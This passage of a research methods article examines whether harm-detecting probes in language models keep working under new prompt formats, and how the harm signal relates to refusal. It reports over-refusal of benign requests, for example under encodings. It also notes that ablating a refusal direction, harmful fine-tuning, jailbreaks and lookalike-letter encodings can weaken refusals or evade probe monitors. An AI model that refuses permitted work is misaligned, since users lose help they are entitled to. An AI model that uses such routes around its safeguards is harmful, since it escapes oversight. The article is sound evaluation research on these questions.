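This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm. Adding that direction pushes the model towards "No" however it classifies the request, which could hide a rise in judged harm. Subtracting it pushes the model towards "Certainly", the answer it was already giving to harmful requests, which could hide a fall in judged harm.

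Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since some wordings led a model to answer the original request. They describe their results as an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ.

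Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to repeat the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. A harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. But when a stricter version compared the harm direction with random directions at the same strength, the harm direction flipped no replies on Llama and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

### How general the separation is

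The geometric separation has held up better than the steering results. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studied a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless prompts were most distinct at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal was largest in the late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. That model detected harm in every language but refused unevenly, which is the opposite of steady refusal with a weaker probe score.

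Refusal may depend on different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how much this shifted the signals for refusal and moral judgment. On OLMo 3 7B, swapping only a small set of directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but 24% of the effect on refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reproduced 79% of the effect on moral judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. The samples were small, and with 42 pairs of requests on OLMo, the interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero. Still, the same probe target could be closely related to what refusal depends on in one model and only distantly related in another.

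A model that reasons before it answers may decide whether to refuse during its reasoning, after the prompt ends. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Text arguing that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests, while text arguing the opposite made it comply with six of ten harmful ones. A probe applied only to prompt tokens cannot detect such changes.

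*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing a single refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. It also found that the activations of benign requests the model wrongly refused overlapped with those of requests it accepted. Zhao and colleagues had found wrongly refused benign requests closer to refused harmful ones at the last prompt token. Differences in models and prompts may explain the disagreement, but the overlap suggests that there is more than one route to refusal and that a probe could miss some of them.

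Many probes read the last prompt token, so these findings affect how to interpret a weaker score. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a probe at that token may mostly have learned refusal, even if its labels were "harmful" and "benign". The model refused nearly all the harmful prompts in the probe's training data and accepted nearly all the benign ones, so labeling the prompts by refusal would have given almost the same labels. A harm signal that fades while refusal continues would not explain why such a probe responds less. It would be more natural to suspect that the probe fits the new format poorly, or that the model refuses through a different mechanism in that format. A fading harm signal is a better explanation when the probe reads the end of the instruction.

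But even a classifier built at the end of the instruction can respond weakly because it fits the new texts poorly. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness measure into a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on an OpenAI moderation dataset whose texts are mostly not instructions. On Qwen2, it caught 21.5% of the sexual content, and 94.1% after they added a few examples from the new dataset to its harmful group. They report these figures only for harmful texts, so some of the gain may come from the detector flagging more texts of every kind. The harmfulness directions also varied much more between kinds of harm than the refusal directions did, so a probe trained on a few kinds may miss others.

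### What a dissociation can show

If a new format lowers the probe score but leaves refusal unchanged, someone might conclude that the two depend on different things. This is an inference from a dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long used. A brain-damaged patient known as D.F. could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but she could push the card through the slot. Researchers concluded that judging orientation and using it to guide an action are different abilities.

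This is a single dissociation, because the damage impairs one task and spares another. Its weakness is that the spared task may just be easier. Both tasks could depend on the same ability, with only enough of it left for the easier one.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955 for a pattern that avoids this objection. One patient fails at task A but manages task B, and another does the reverse, so one task being easier can't alone explain the results. Tim Shallice later set out the method and its assumptions in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988).

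Steady refusal with a weaker probe score is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a change that lowers refusal but leaves the probe score alone. Zhao and colleagues report something close to this. After they trained models on 50 to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests while the harmfulness measure barely changed. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) also lowered the refusal measure while the harmfulness measure stayed high. But such results can be combined with a weaker probe score in a new format only if both come from the same probe and the same model.

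Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object that a single process can produce both kinds of dissociation. To illustrate this with the auditor's numbers, suppose one internal score determines both outcomes. The model refuses when the score is above −2, and the probe flags the request when the score is above 0. As before, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5.

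| Mean score | Requests refused | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 100% | 98% |
| +1 | 98% | 75% |
| 0 | 91% | 50% |
| −1 | 75% | 25% |
| −3 | 25% | 2% |

When the mean falls from +3 to +1, flags drop as they did for the auditor. Refusals drop only from about 100% to 98%, because a mean of +1 is still two standard deviations above the refusal threshold. This also matches what she found, so a single quantity is enough to explain her table.

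This calculation works through the case where the harm signal is weaker. In that case, if another format lowered the mean further, to −1, the model would refuse only 75% of the harmful requests, so it would have less margin than its steady refusal rate suggests. If refusal instead depended on a separate quantity, the probe score could fall further without affecting refusal.

The same score can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose a different format raises the mean score of benign requests from −6 to −3. Refusals of benign requests rise from 0.4% to 25%, while flags rise only from about 0% to 2%. One format then mainly changes flags on harmful requests and another mainly changes refusals of benign requests, even though refusals and flags both depend on the same score.

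It would also be a mistake to conclude that refusals and AUROC depend on the same quantity just because both fell in Pan and colleagues' agent format. The format could have damaged two quantities at once. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* points out that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for concluding that there is more than one underlying dimension.

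### State-trace analysis

A sharper test, called state-trace analysis, compares how refusal rate and mean probe score order many conditions. If refusal and the probe score both rise with one internal quantity, then plotting refusal rate against mean probe score, with one point per condition, should put all the points on a single curve that never goes down. The curve can be straight, bent or flat in places, so different thresholds and ceilings cause no problem.

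The rows of the calculated table lie on such a curve. Suppose that the new format has a mean probe score of +1 and a refusal rate of 98%, while a role-play format has +2 and 80%. No rising curve can pass through both points. If the differences are too large to be noise, a single quantity cannot explain both measures. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking, instead of for a dissociation, for this kind of pattern, which they call a reversed association.

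Psychologists have found that this standard changes many conclusions. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) describes an experiment where people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether the argument was valid. Other researchers had taken this as evidence for two kinds of reasoning, one fast and one slow. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the approval rates with time pressure against those without it, the four points fell very close to one rising curve, so people might have been judging only how strong each argument seemed.

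Stephens and colleagues then reanalysed data from 9 papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, all of which supporters of two-process theories had cited as evidence. Many of the dissociations disappeared. To check whether a departure from the curve was more than noise, they used a statistical test that measures how far the data fall from the best-fitting rising curve and compares that misfit with what would occur by chance in data simulated from a single quantity.

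A broken curve would show that one shared quantity isn't enough to explain both probe scores and refusal, but it wouldn't identify the second quantity. A format that lowers every probe score by a constant without changing refusal is itself a second influence and can break the curve. The curve can also break because of surface cues or because the signal has moved to another token. A broken curve therefore isn't evidence for a separate refusal quantity until other checks have made these explanations unlikely.

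Benign prompts help here because they give each format a second point on the plot. If a format shifts every probe score equally, its harmful and benign points move sideways by the same amount. If the model refuses the format itself, the benign point rises to the level of the harmful one. The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones, and the score gap is the same difference in probe scores. Plotting one gap against the other cancels any constant shift in the scores. But refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, so the harm gap also shrinks when a model refuses nearly everything, and different pairs of refusal rates can have the same gap. The gap plot is therefore safer as an addition to the original plot than as a replacement.

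A single curve is also limited evidence for a single quantity. According to *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, points from several processes are overwhelmingly likely to fall off the curve. But *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, explains that several quantities can still produce one curve if the two measures depend on them in closely related ways. For example, if every format in a test weakens harm and refusal together, two separate quantities would look like one.

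The method also assumes that each measure only rises, or stays level, as the underlying quantity rises. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that a broken curve may mean this assumption was wrong. The assumption could easily fail for refusals. A model may answer a message about self-harm with support and a helpline number, even though its harm signal is strong. If the judge does not count this as a refusal, the refusal rate can fall as the harm signal rises, and the curve would bend down even with only one underlying quantity.

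The most common practical problem is likely to be refusal rates close to 100%. If a model refuses 98% to 100% of harmful requests in every format, the points form an almost flat line, and a rising curve fits them whatever the probe scores are. Adding more formats with similar refusal rates would not help. The test needs conditions in which the refusal rate varies, such as milder requests, jailbreaks or languages in which the model sometimes complies.

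## Building a prompt set that separates harm from format

The auditor in the invented example sent only harmful requests, so she can't tell whether the model still detects harm in the new format or refuses everything written in it. She also can't tell which part of the format lowered the probe score. She needs a prompt set in which harm and format vary independently. Every harmful request should have a benign partner on the same theme. The model should receive both in plain form, in a template-only condition (the new format's wrapper around unchanged text), and in the full new format. She needs to measure the refusal rate and probe scores for each of the six resulting groups.

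Zhang and colleagues used this design to measure refusals with their lookalike letters. They also added a probe, which gave a nearly perfect result that they later withdrew. Their mistakes are as useful to know about as their findings because most would be easy to repeat.

### Pairing the requests

The prompts came from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity that enriches its owner, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations in this way. A model that refuses only the first is responding to more than the topic. If the benign requests were about cooking, the topic alone could explain why the model refused only the harmful ones.

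A stricter method changes as few words as possible. *XSTest* (2023) edits safe prompts until they are clearly unsafe, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. The safe and unsafe versions are closer in wording and length than prompts matched by theme, but they are all short, single-sentence questions.

The benign requests need checking too. Chao and colleagues warn that some of theirs are borderline, and that companies might disagree about whether a model should refuse them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) kept a pair only if at least two of three model judges found the original unambiguously harmful and the rewrite unambiguously benign. A blind human check of 15 pairs matched the labels on 29 of 30 prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) had a validator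 judge whether each benign prompt was answerable and unlikely to be refused.

Researchers should do this filtering on the plain text, before looking at any results in the new format. Dropping the benign requests that the model refused in the new format removes the evidence that it refuses the format itself.

### The template-only condition

In the full format, Zhang and colleagues replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and began the prompt with a sentence announcing the encoding. In the template-only condition, they put the same sentence before ordinary text.

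Llama 3.1 8B's harm gap fell from +0.82 in plain form to 0.00 in the full format, because its refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 99%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 92% to 99%, which on its own would look like an improvement in safety. All four models refused more than 90% of the encoded harmful requests, but their refusals of encoded benign requests ranged from 30% to 99%, so a test without benign requests would have shown almost none of the difference between them.

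Zhang and colleagues measured the template-only condition in a second run, whose results closely matched those of the first. The table shows the percentage of harmful and benign requests that each model refused in that run, followed by the harm gap.

| Model | Plain | Template-only | Full format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 (+0.83) | 99 / 83 (+0.16) | 98 / 99 (−0.01) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 (+0.82) | 92 / 12 (+0.80) | 88 / 33 (+0.55) |
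| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 (+0.80) | 98 / 46 (+0.52) | 93 / 50 (+0.43) |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 (+0.36) | 60 / 12 (+0.48) | 91 / 64 (+0.27) |

On Llama, the wrapper alone accounted for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in the harm gap. On Tülu, it accounted for 0.28 of the 0.37 drop, and the further drop from the letters was too small to distinguish from zero. On Qwen, the wrapper had almost no effect and the letters narrowed the gap by 0.25. On Mistral, the wrapper seemed to widen the gap by 0.12, although that change could be noise, and the letters then narrowed it by 0.21. Someone who compared only the plain and full formats would have attributed the drop on Llama to the letters, when most of it came from the one-sentence wrapper.

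A weakness of this condition is that the sentence announces an encoding, but ordinary text follows. Llama may have refused partly because of this mismatch. A second wrapper of similar length that announces nothing unusual would help to test that.

The plain condition is just as necessary. Tülu 3's developers published the model at three stages of its training after pretraining. Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded benign requests fell from 79% to 48%, and Zhang and colleagues at first concluded that the training was gradually restoring the harm gap under encoding. They then measured the plain prompts and found that refusals of benign requests had fallen there too, from 45% to 16%. The harm gap had risen from +0.55 to +0.80 in plain text and from +0.20 to +0.46 under encoding. They withdrew the claim because the shortfall under encoding had barely changed.

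### More than one wrapper

A single wrapper may not be typical of its kind. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction between the two versions of the same tasks. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37.

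The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and how well the model distinguished tests from ordinary use was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Noël estimated that, with a single pair of wordings, the reliability of such comparisons would be about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited test items. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

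The effect is probably smaller for safety probes, because harm depends on the request, while the label in Noël's experiment depended on the wrapper. It is still a good reason to write several versions of the new wrapper and report results for each.

The same applies to the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues used mathematical bold letters instead of Cyrillic ones, Llama's harm gap was +0.18 rather than zero, so a gap that collapses in one new format won't necessarily collapse in others.

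### Checking that the model understands

A model may fail to help because it can't read the request. Mistral refused every request written in the mathematical bold letters, harmful and benign, but it couldn't decode any of them, so its harm gap of zero in that format doesn't show how it responds to harm.

To check whether a model understands encoded requests, researchers usually ask it separately to decode and restate each one. For most of their project, Zhang and colleagues did this only for harmful requests, so they couldn't tell whether the models refused benign requests more often because they understood fewer of them. When they tested both kinds, the decoding rates for harmful and benign requests differed by no more than 2 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. The exception was Tülu, which decoded 88% of harmful requests and 78% of benign ones when they were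 written in lookalike letters. The researchers also included two encodings that none of the models could read, to confirm that the check could detect failure.

The first scoring rule for this check required an exact match, so it counted a restatement with one wrong word as a failure. A more tolerant rule changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded".

Misunderstanding is also a problem in translated prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers in which models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave no harmful help. In English, 70% of these answers were refusals. In six other languages, the share ranged from 23% to 61%, and failures to give a usable answer were more common. A judge that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would report the models as safer than they are.

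Keeping only the requests that the model understood introduces a bias. The format affects which requests the model understands, so the remaining requests may be easier or blunter than those in the plain condition. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) makes this point about translated prompts, where its comprehension check succeeded on only 70% of items. It reports results for the understood items as a check on the main analysis, not as a replacement for it. Restricting the analysis to these items changed two estimated effects of translation from 5.3 percentage points each to 4.6 and 6.0.

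### Matching length

The harmful requests in JailbreakBench average 86 characters and the benign ones 74. Ranking the requests by length alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. Longer requests stay longer after encoding, so length remains a cue in the new format.

One remedy is to choose requests with matching lengths. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user prompts from each. With only 100 pairs, that would discard too many, so keeping them all and comparing harmful and benign requests within length bands is more practical. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for length, the harm gap changed by at most 0.024, so length explains almost none of the refusal results. A probe needs a separate check because it can respond to length even when length doesn't affect refusal.

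### Held-out requests

Zhang and colleagues withdrew a probe result that had looked like strong evidence that encoding leaves the harm signal intact. They had fitted a harm direction on the plain versions of all their prompts and applied it, without refitting, to the encoded versions. On all four models, this direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly.

The flaw was that the fit had already used every request, with its label. Suppose that request *i* has the activation *x*ᵢ in plain form and *x*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ after encoding. If its plain score is *s*ᵢ, its encoded score is

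*w* · (*x*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ) + *b* = *s*ᵢ + *w* · *d*ᵢ

If the encoding shifts every score by about the same amount, the encoded requests keep the ranking that the probe gave its training prompts. That ranking is nearly always excellent, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can usually separate only 200 prompts even with random labels. The high AUROC may therefore show only that the model gives similar activations to both versions of a request.

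The AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811 on held-out requests, which were not used for fitting in any format. The lowest value is below the 0.654 obtained from length alone.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes how to measure this kind of leakage. In its example, an AUROC of 0.985 had looked like evidence of an intact harm signal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the requests at random into two halves.
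2. Fit the probe on the plain versions of one half.
3. Score the encoded versions of both halves and compute an AUROC for each.
4. Repeat with new splits, 200 times in this case, and average the results.

The probe's AUROC on the unseen half measures transfer, and how far it falls below the AUROC on the seen half measures leakage. Both figures come from the same probe, so a smaller training set can't explain the difference. Using this comparison, Zhang and colleagues found an advantage of 0.19 to 0.38 for seen requests.

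*Unread or Unenforced?* measures transfer with a probe trained on 50% of the requests, but it compares the result with a plain-text figure from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 80%. Part of the apparent loss could therefore come from the smaller training set. Using the same halves of the requests for both figures would prevent this.

The procedure also splits the harmful and benign requests independently, so a held-out request may have its partner in the training half. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows that this can badly distort results. Its probe data consisted of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. When each pair was split between training and test data, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because each test item resembled a training item with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56%. Requests that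 share only a theme are less alike, so the effect should be smaller, but keeping partners in the same half has no downside.

The effect of leakage on AUROC varies a lot. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes models for errors in their reasoning, kept all variants of a problem in the same part of the data and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.003. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a study of brain recordings, a depression classifier had an AUROC of 0.9996 when recordings from the same person appeared in both training and test data, and 0.939 when they didn't. An old result without held-out items may still be right, but finding out how much of it is due to leakage requires repeating the test with held-out items.

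### Why a permutation test missed the leak

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the AUROC each time. If the real AUROC is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. But ordinary shuffling also makes memorised labels useless, because a request's training label no longer predicts its test label. The shuffled AUROCs therefore cluster around 0.5, and the real one exceeds them whether the probe detects harm or only recognises requests.

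Medical researchers have a version of the test that does detect the problem. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for Parkinson's disease trained on repeated recordings from the same people. They shuffled the diagnoses between people but gave each person the same shuffled diagnosis in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn to recognise the person but not the disease. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROCs for shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the AUROC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier had apparently learned little except who was speaking.

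The equivalent for a safety probe is to give each request one random label and use it for both the plain and the encoded version. If the AUROC stays far above 0.5, the probe is recognising individual requests. The test has to include requests the probe saw in training. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained its probes on shuffled labels and obtained AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.52, including on held-out content. Even a probe that had memorised every training example would score about 0.5 on held-out content, so the protection against memorisation there comes from holding items out rather than from shuffling labels.

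Zhang and colleagues' second safeguard failed for a different reason. It required the probe to do better on a readable encoding than on encodings that the model couldn't decode. When a model can't decode a text, its activation on that text is unlikely to resemble its activation on the plain version, so there is little leakage. Leakage was strong on the readable encoding, so it could help the probe pass the test.

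Even the corrected figures don't show whether the encoding degraded the harm signal or left it intact but unused by refusal, because the AUROC would also fall if an intact signal lay along a direction the probe doesn't measure. The refusal rates don't settle this either, because the models refused nearly all the encoded harmful requests, so any remaining difference in how strongly they responded to harm would be hard to see.

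### Checking the judge in every condition

The judge in this experiment counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the encoded text or was irrelevant. Two independent annotator models from other families labeled 63% and 49% of the replies counted as refusals as repetition or irrelevance. So when a model "still refuses" in a new format, it may often have failed to answer without declining the request.

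Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the harm gap without the replies that repeated the text. They rejected a condition if the gap moved by more than half the width of its confidence interval. Lookalike letters passed on all four models. Other encodings often failed, including one that inserts an invisible character after every letter. With that encoding, the final Tülu model repeated the text in 67 of 100 replies to harmful requests and 74 of 100 replies to benign ones. Its harm gap was +0.46 as first calculated, +0.69 without the repetitions, and +0.17 with every repetition counted as a refusal.

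This check doesn't remove irrelevant replies, so a separate label for non-answers is safer. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models on spoken requests, uses the labels "refused", "jailbroken" and "deflected". In 360 comparisons with human annotators, its judge confused refusal with compliance only twice, but 52 disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection. This label therefore needs the most careful definition.

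Human reviewers should check a sample of the judge's verdicts from every condition, both harmful and benign. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers labeled 200 responses and agreed with the judge almost perfectly, with chance-corrected scores of 0.89 and 0.93. Zhang and colleagues also checked 200 responses, but only with their two model annotators. When an annotator labeled a response as engaging with the request, the judge called it a refusal 4% to 5% of the time. The judge missed a similar share of refusals.

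One of those annotators declined to label 27 of the 200 responses, and it declined more often when the request was harmful. *JudgeSense* (2026) found a similar problem in a judge that declined a quarter of the items in one task. Leaving such items out can bias the result because they differ from the rest. It is better to count them separately in each condition and to calculate the refusal rate twice, once with all the missing verdicts counted as refusals and once with none of them counted as refusals.

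### Saving every verdict

Zhang and colleagues kept the verdicts on individual requests for the encoded prompts but only the overall rates for the plain and template-only ones. Each request appeared in all three conditions, so with all the individual verdicts they could have compared the same request across conditions, which usually gives a more precise estimate. Instead, they had to treat the conditions as if they contained different requests.

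Between the first and last stages of Tülu's training, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be due to chance. The harm gap on encoded prompts rose by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38). Because the researchers had recorded verdicts for the same 200 encoded prompts, harmful and benign, at both stages, they could show that this rise was more than chance.

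A useful record contains the request, its partner, the condition, the wrapper version, the full response, the verdict, the comprehension result and the probe score. It should also distinguish "no" from "not measured". At one stage, Zhang and colleagues' software recorded missing probe readings as negative, which produced a group of false results.

Even with random sampling switched off, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical in a second run, because processing the prompts in different batches changes how the computer rounds its sums. Some verdicts changed as well, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06. It is sensible to run all the conditions for a model in one job, repeat the whole job at least once, and record every run.

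Some pairs should stay unused until the analysis is fixed. Holding requests out of the probe's training data is not enough if the same requests are used to choose the layer, the threshold or the encoding. Zhang and colleagues made all these choices on the 200 prompts they reported on, and they plan to repeat the work, choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

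## Measuring how much of the probe's signal transfers

Suppose the auditor in the invented example adds 100 benign requests to her 100 harmful ones. The benign requests' mean score in plain chat is −5 (slightly higher than the −6 assumed earlier), and their standard deviation is also 1.5. The new format raises the benign mean to −1 in case A and lowers it to −7 in case B. The harmful requests have the same scores in both cases.

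| | Plain chat | New format, case A | New format, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmful | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean score, benign | −5 | −1 | −7 |
| Score gap | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| AUROC | above 0.999 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| Flagged at threshold 0, harmful / benign | 98% / under 0.1% | 75% / 25% | 75% / under 0.1% |
| Flagged at threshold −2, harmful / benign | over 99.9% / 2% | 98% / 75% | 98% / under 0.1% |

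In case B, the format lowered every score by 2, so moving the threshold to −2 fully corrects for the shift. In case A, the scores of harmful and benign requests overlap, so no threshold separates them well. A threshold of −2 catches 98% of the harmful requests but also flags 75% of the benign ones. Keeping false positives to 1% would require a threshold of about +2.5, which catches only 16% of the harmful requests.

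Only the benign requests distinguish the two cases. A format can raise the scores of the negative class, as the multiple-choice layouts did in Devbunova's experiment on evaluation awareness.

### Four numbers to report

A transfer test should report the AUROC in each format, the detection and false-positive rates at the old threshold, the share of the score gap that remains, and the AUROC of a probe refitted on the new format, because any one of these can be misleading without the others.

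AUROC stays the same under any change that preserves the ranking. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a probe with a high AUROC can still be systematically overconfident or underconfident. AUROC also responds little to changes in the score gap when it is near its maximum. If the auditor's score gap shrank from 8 to 6, her AUROC would fall only from 0.9999 to 0.998.

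The score gap reveals that loss, but it depends on the scale of the scores. A format that halved every score would halve the gap without changing the ranking or the flags at a threshold of zero. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation *σ* of the scores within each group avoids this:

*d*′ = (harmful mean − benign mean) / *σ*

If both groups are normally distributed with the same *σ*, the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean *d*′*σ* and standard deviation √2 *σ*. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so, as Tsatsos explains,

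AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. In case A, *d*′ is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, which gives 0.83.

The percentage of a signal that transfers depends on the measure. Case A retains 25% of the original *d*′ but 65% of the original AUROC's margin above chance (0.5). Pan and colleagues' direction kept 56% of its AUROC margin above chance in the full agent prompt, but the same AUROCs correspond to only about 44% of the original *d*′. Anyone claiming that "half the signal transfers" should state which measure they used.

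Real scores can also be far from normally distributed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of harmful and benign reference prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for an attack that appends a suffix to the request, but it caught only 11% of the attack prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Their scores were concentrated just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to allow 7.6% false positives would have caught all of these prompts. Plotting the attack and benign scores makes this pattern easy to see.

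### Resetting the threshold

You need only benign prompts in the new format to reset a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the new threshold is the score that 99% of them fall below. This restores the probe's performance in case B. In case A it controls the false alarms, but the probe loses most of its ability to detect harmful prompts.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found both a shift in probe scores and some loss of signal. They fitted probes on six models and applied them, unchanged, after fine-tuning had damaged the models' refusals. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, but accuracy at the original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of the 72, where guessing would give 50%.

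The researchers then set new thresholds using only benign prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, with separate prompts for fitting, setting the threshold and testing, this raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts from 60% to 71%, well short of full recovery. The same procedure lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points on a model whose fine-tuning had been harmless, so it is better not to reset a threshold without evidence of a shift.

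The benign prompts should also resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly's curated instructions. With those thresholds, linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real user messages. When the researchers reset the thresholds on ToxicChat to remove the extra false alarms, average detection across the jailbreak families fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model.

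The number of benign prompts limits how strict a threshold you can test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for datasets with fewer than 100 benign examples, because a single false positive would exceed 1%.

AUROC also depends on the choice of benign prompts. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, English-trained probes transferred well to low-resource languages when the benign prompts came from an unrelated source. With XSTest's safe prompts, which are worded like the harmful ones, AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B fell by an average of 0.003 in English but 0.276 in low-resource languages. This is another reason to test on paired requests.

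### A refitted probe as a ceiling

In case A, the new format might have weakened the harm signal, or the old probe might just be a poor fit. A probe refitted on the new format helps to distinguish these, because it estimates how much signal a linear probe could find there. The share of *d*′ that the old probe retains is then the product of two factors:

share retained = (old probe's *d*′ in the new format / refitted probe's *d*′ in the new format) × (refitted probe's *d*′ in the new format / old probe's *d*′ in the training format)

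The first factor is how much of the available signal the old probe captures. The second is how much signal is available in the new format compared with the old one. The table gives two possible results for case A, where the old probe's *d*′ fell from 5.33 to 1.33.

| AUROC of the refitted probe | Refitted *d*′ | Available signal captured by the old probe | Signal available compared with plain chat | Share retained |
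|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 41% | 62% | 25% |
| 0.84 | 1.41 | 95% | 26% | 25% |

If a probe refitted at the same layer and token reaches an AUROC of 0.99, much of the harm signal is still available there, and the old probe misses more than half of it. If the refitted probe reaches only 0.84, it is hardly better than the old one, so the signal there has weakened or moved elsewhere.

For a fair comparison, both probes need the same number of training requests, and all figures should come from held-out items. When AUROC is close to 1, it is better to calculate *d*′ from the means and standard deviations, because a perfect AUROC converts to an infinite *d*′.

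The refitted probe only estimates the ceiling, and the old probe can occasionally score higher. Tsatsos fitted one probe to the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and another to its instruction-tuned version, both on XSTest prompts. When he tested them on OR-Bench prompts in the instruction-tuned model, the base model's probe had an AUROC of about 0.76 and the instruction-tuned model's own probe had 0.735.

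A refitted probe may also learn something other than its intended target. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit and told it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The probes were meant to detect the secret bit, but Jayabahu fitted them only on conversations with allies, where the secret bit and the required answer are always the same, so the data don't determine which of the two a probe learns.

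Jayabahu then tested the probes on conversations with rivals under 14 different system prompts. One fixed probe's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the AUROCs of probes refitted for each system prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Readers could easily mistake the wider range for large changes in what the model represents. Under one system prompt, the fixed and refitted probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the fixed probe's AUROC was 0.986 and the refitted probe's was 0.080.

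A refitted safety probe may likewise learn to detect refusal instead of harm, so a high AUROC would not by itself show that the harm signal is still present.

Fixed probes are not always more reliable than refitted ones either. In another of Jayabahu's tests, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Fixed probes, which were fitted on prompts that stated the bit, scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both together.

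### How a direction can rotate without losing accuracy

Tsatsos measured transfer between models, but the same comparison works for prompt formats. He fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from its stronger R1 model.

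The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

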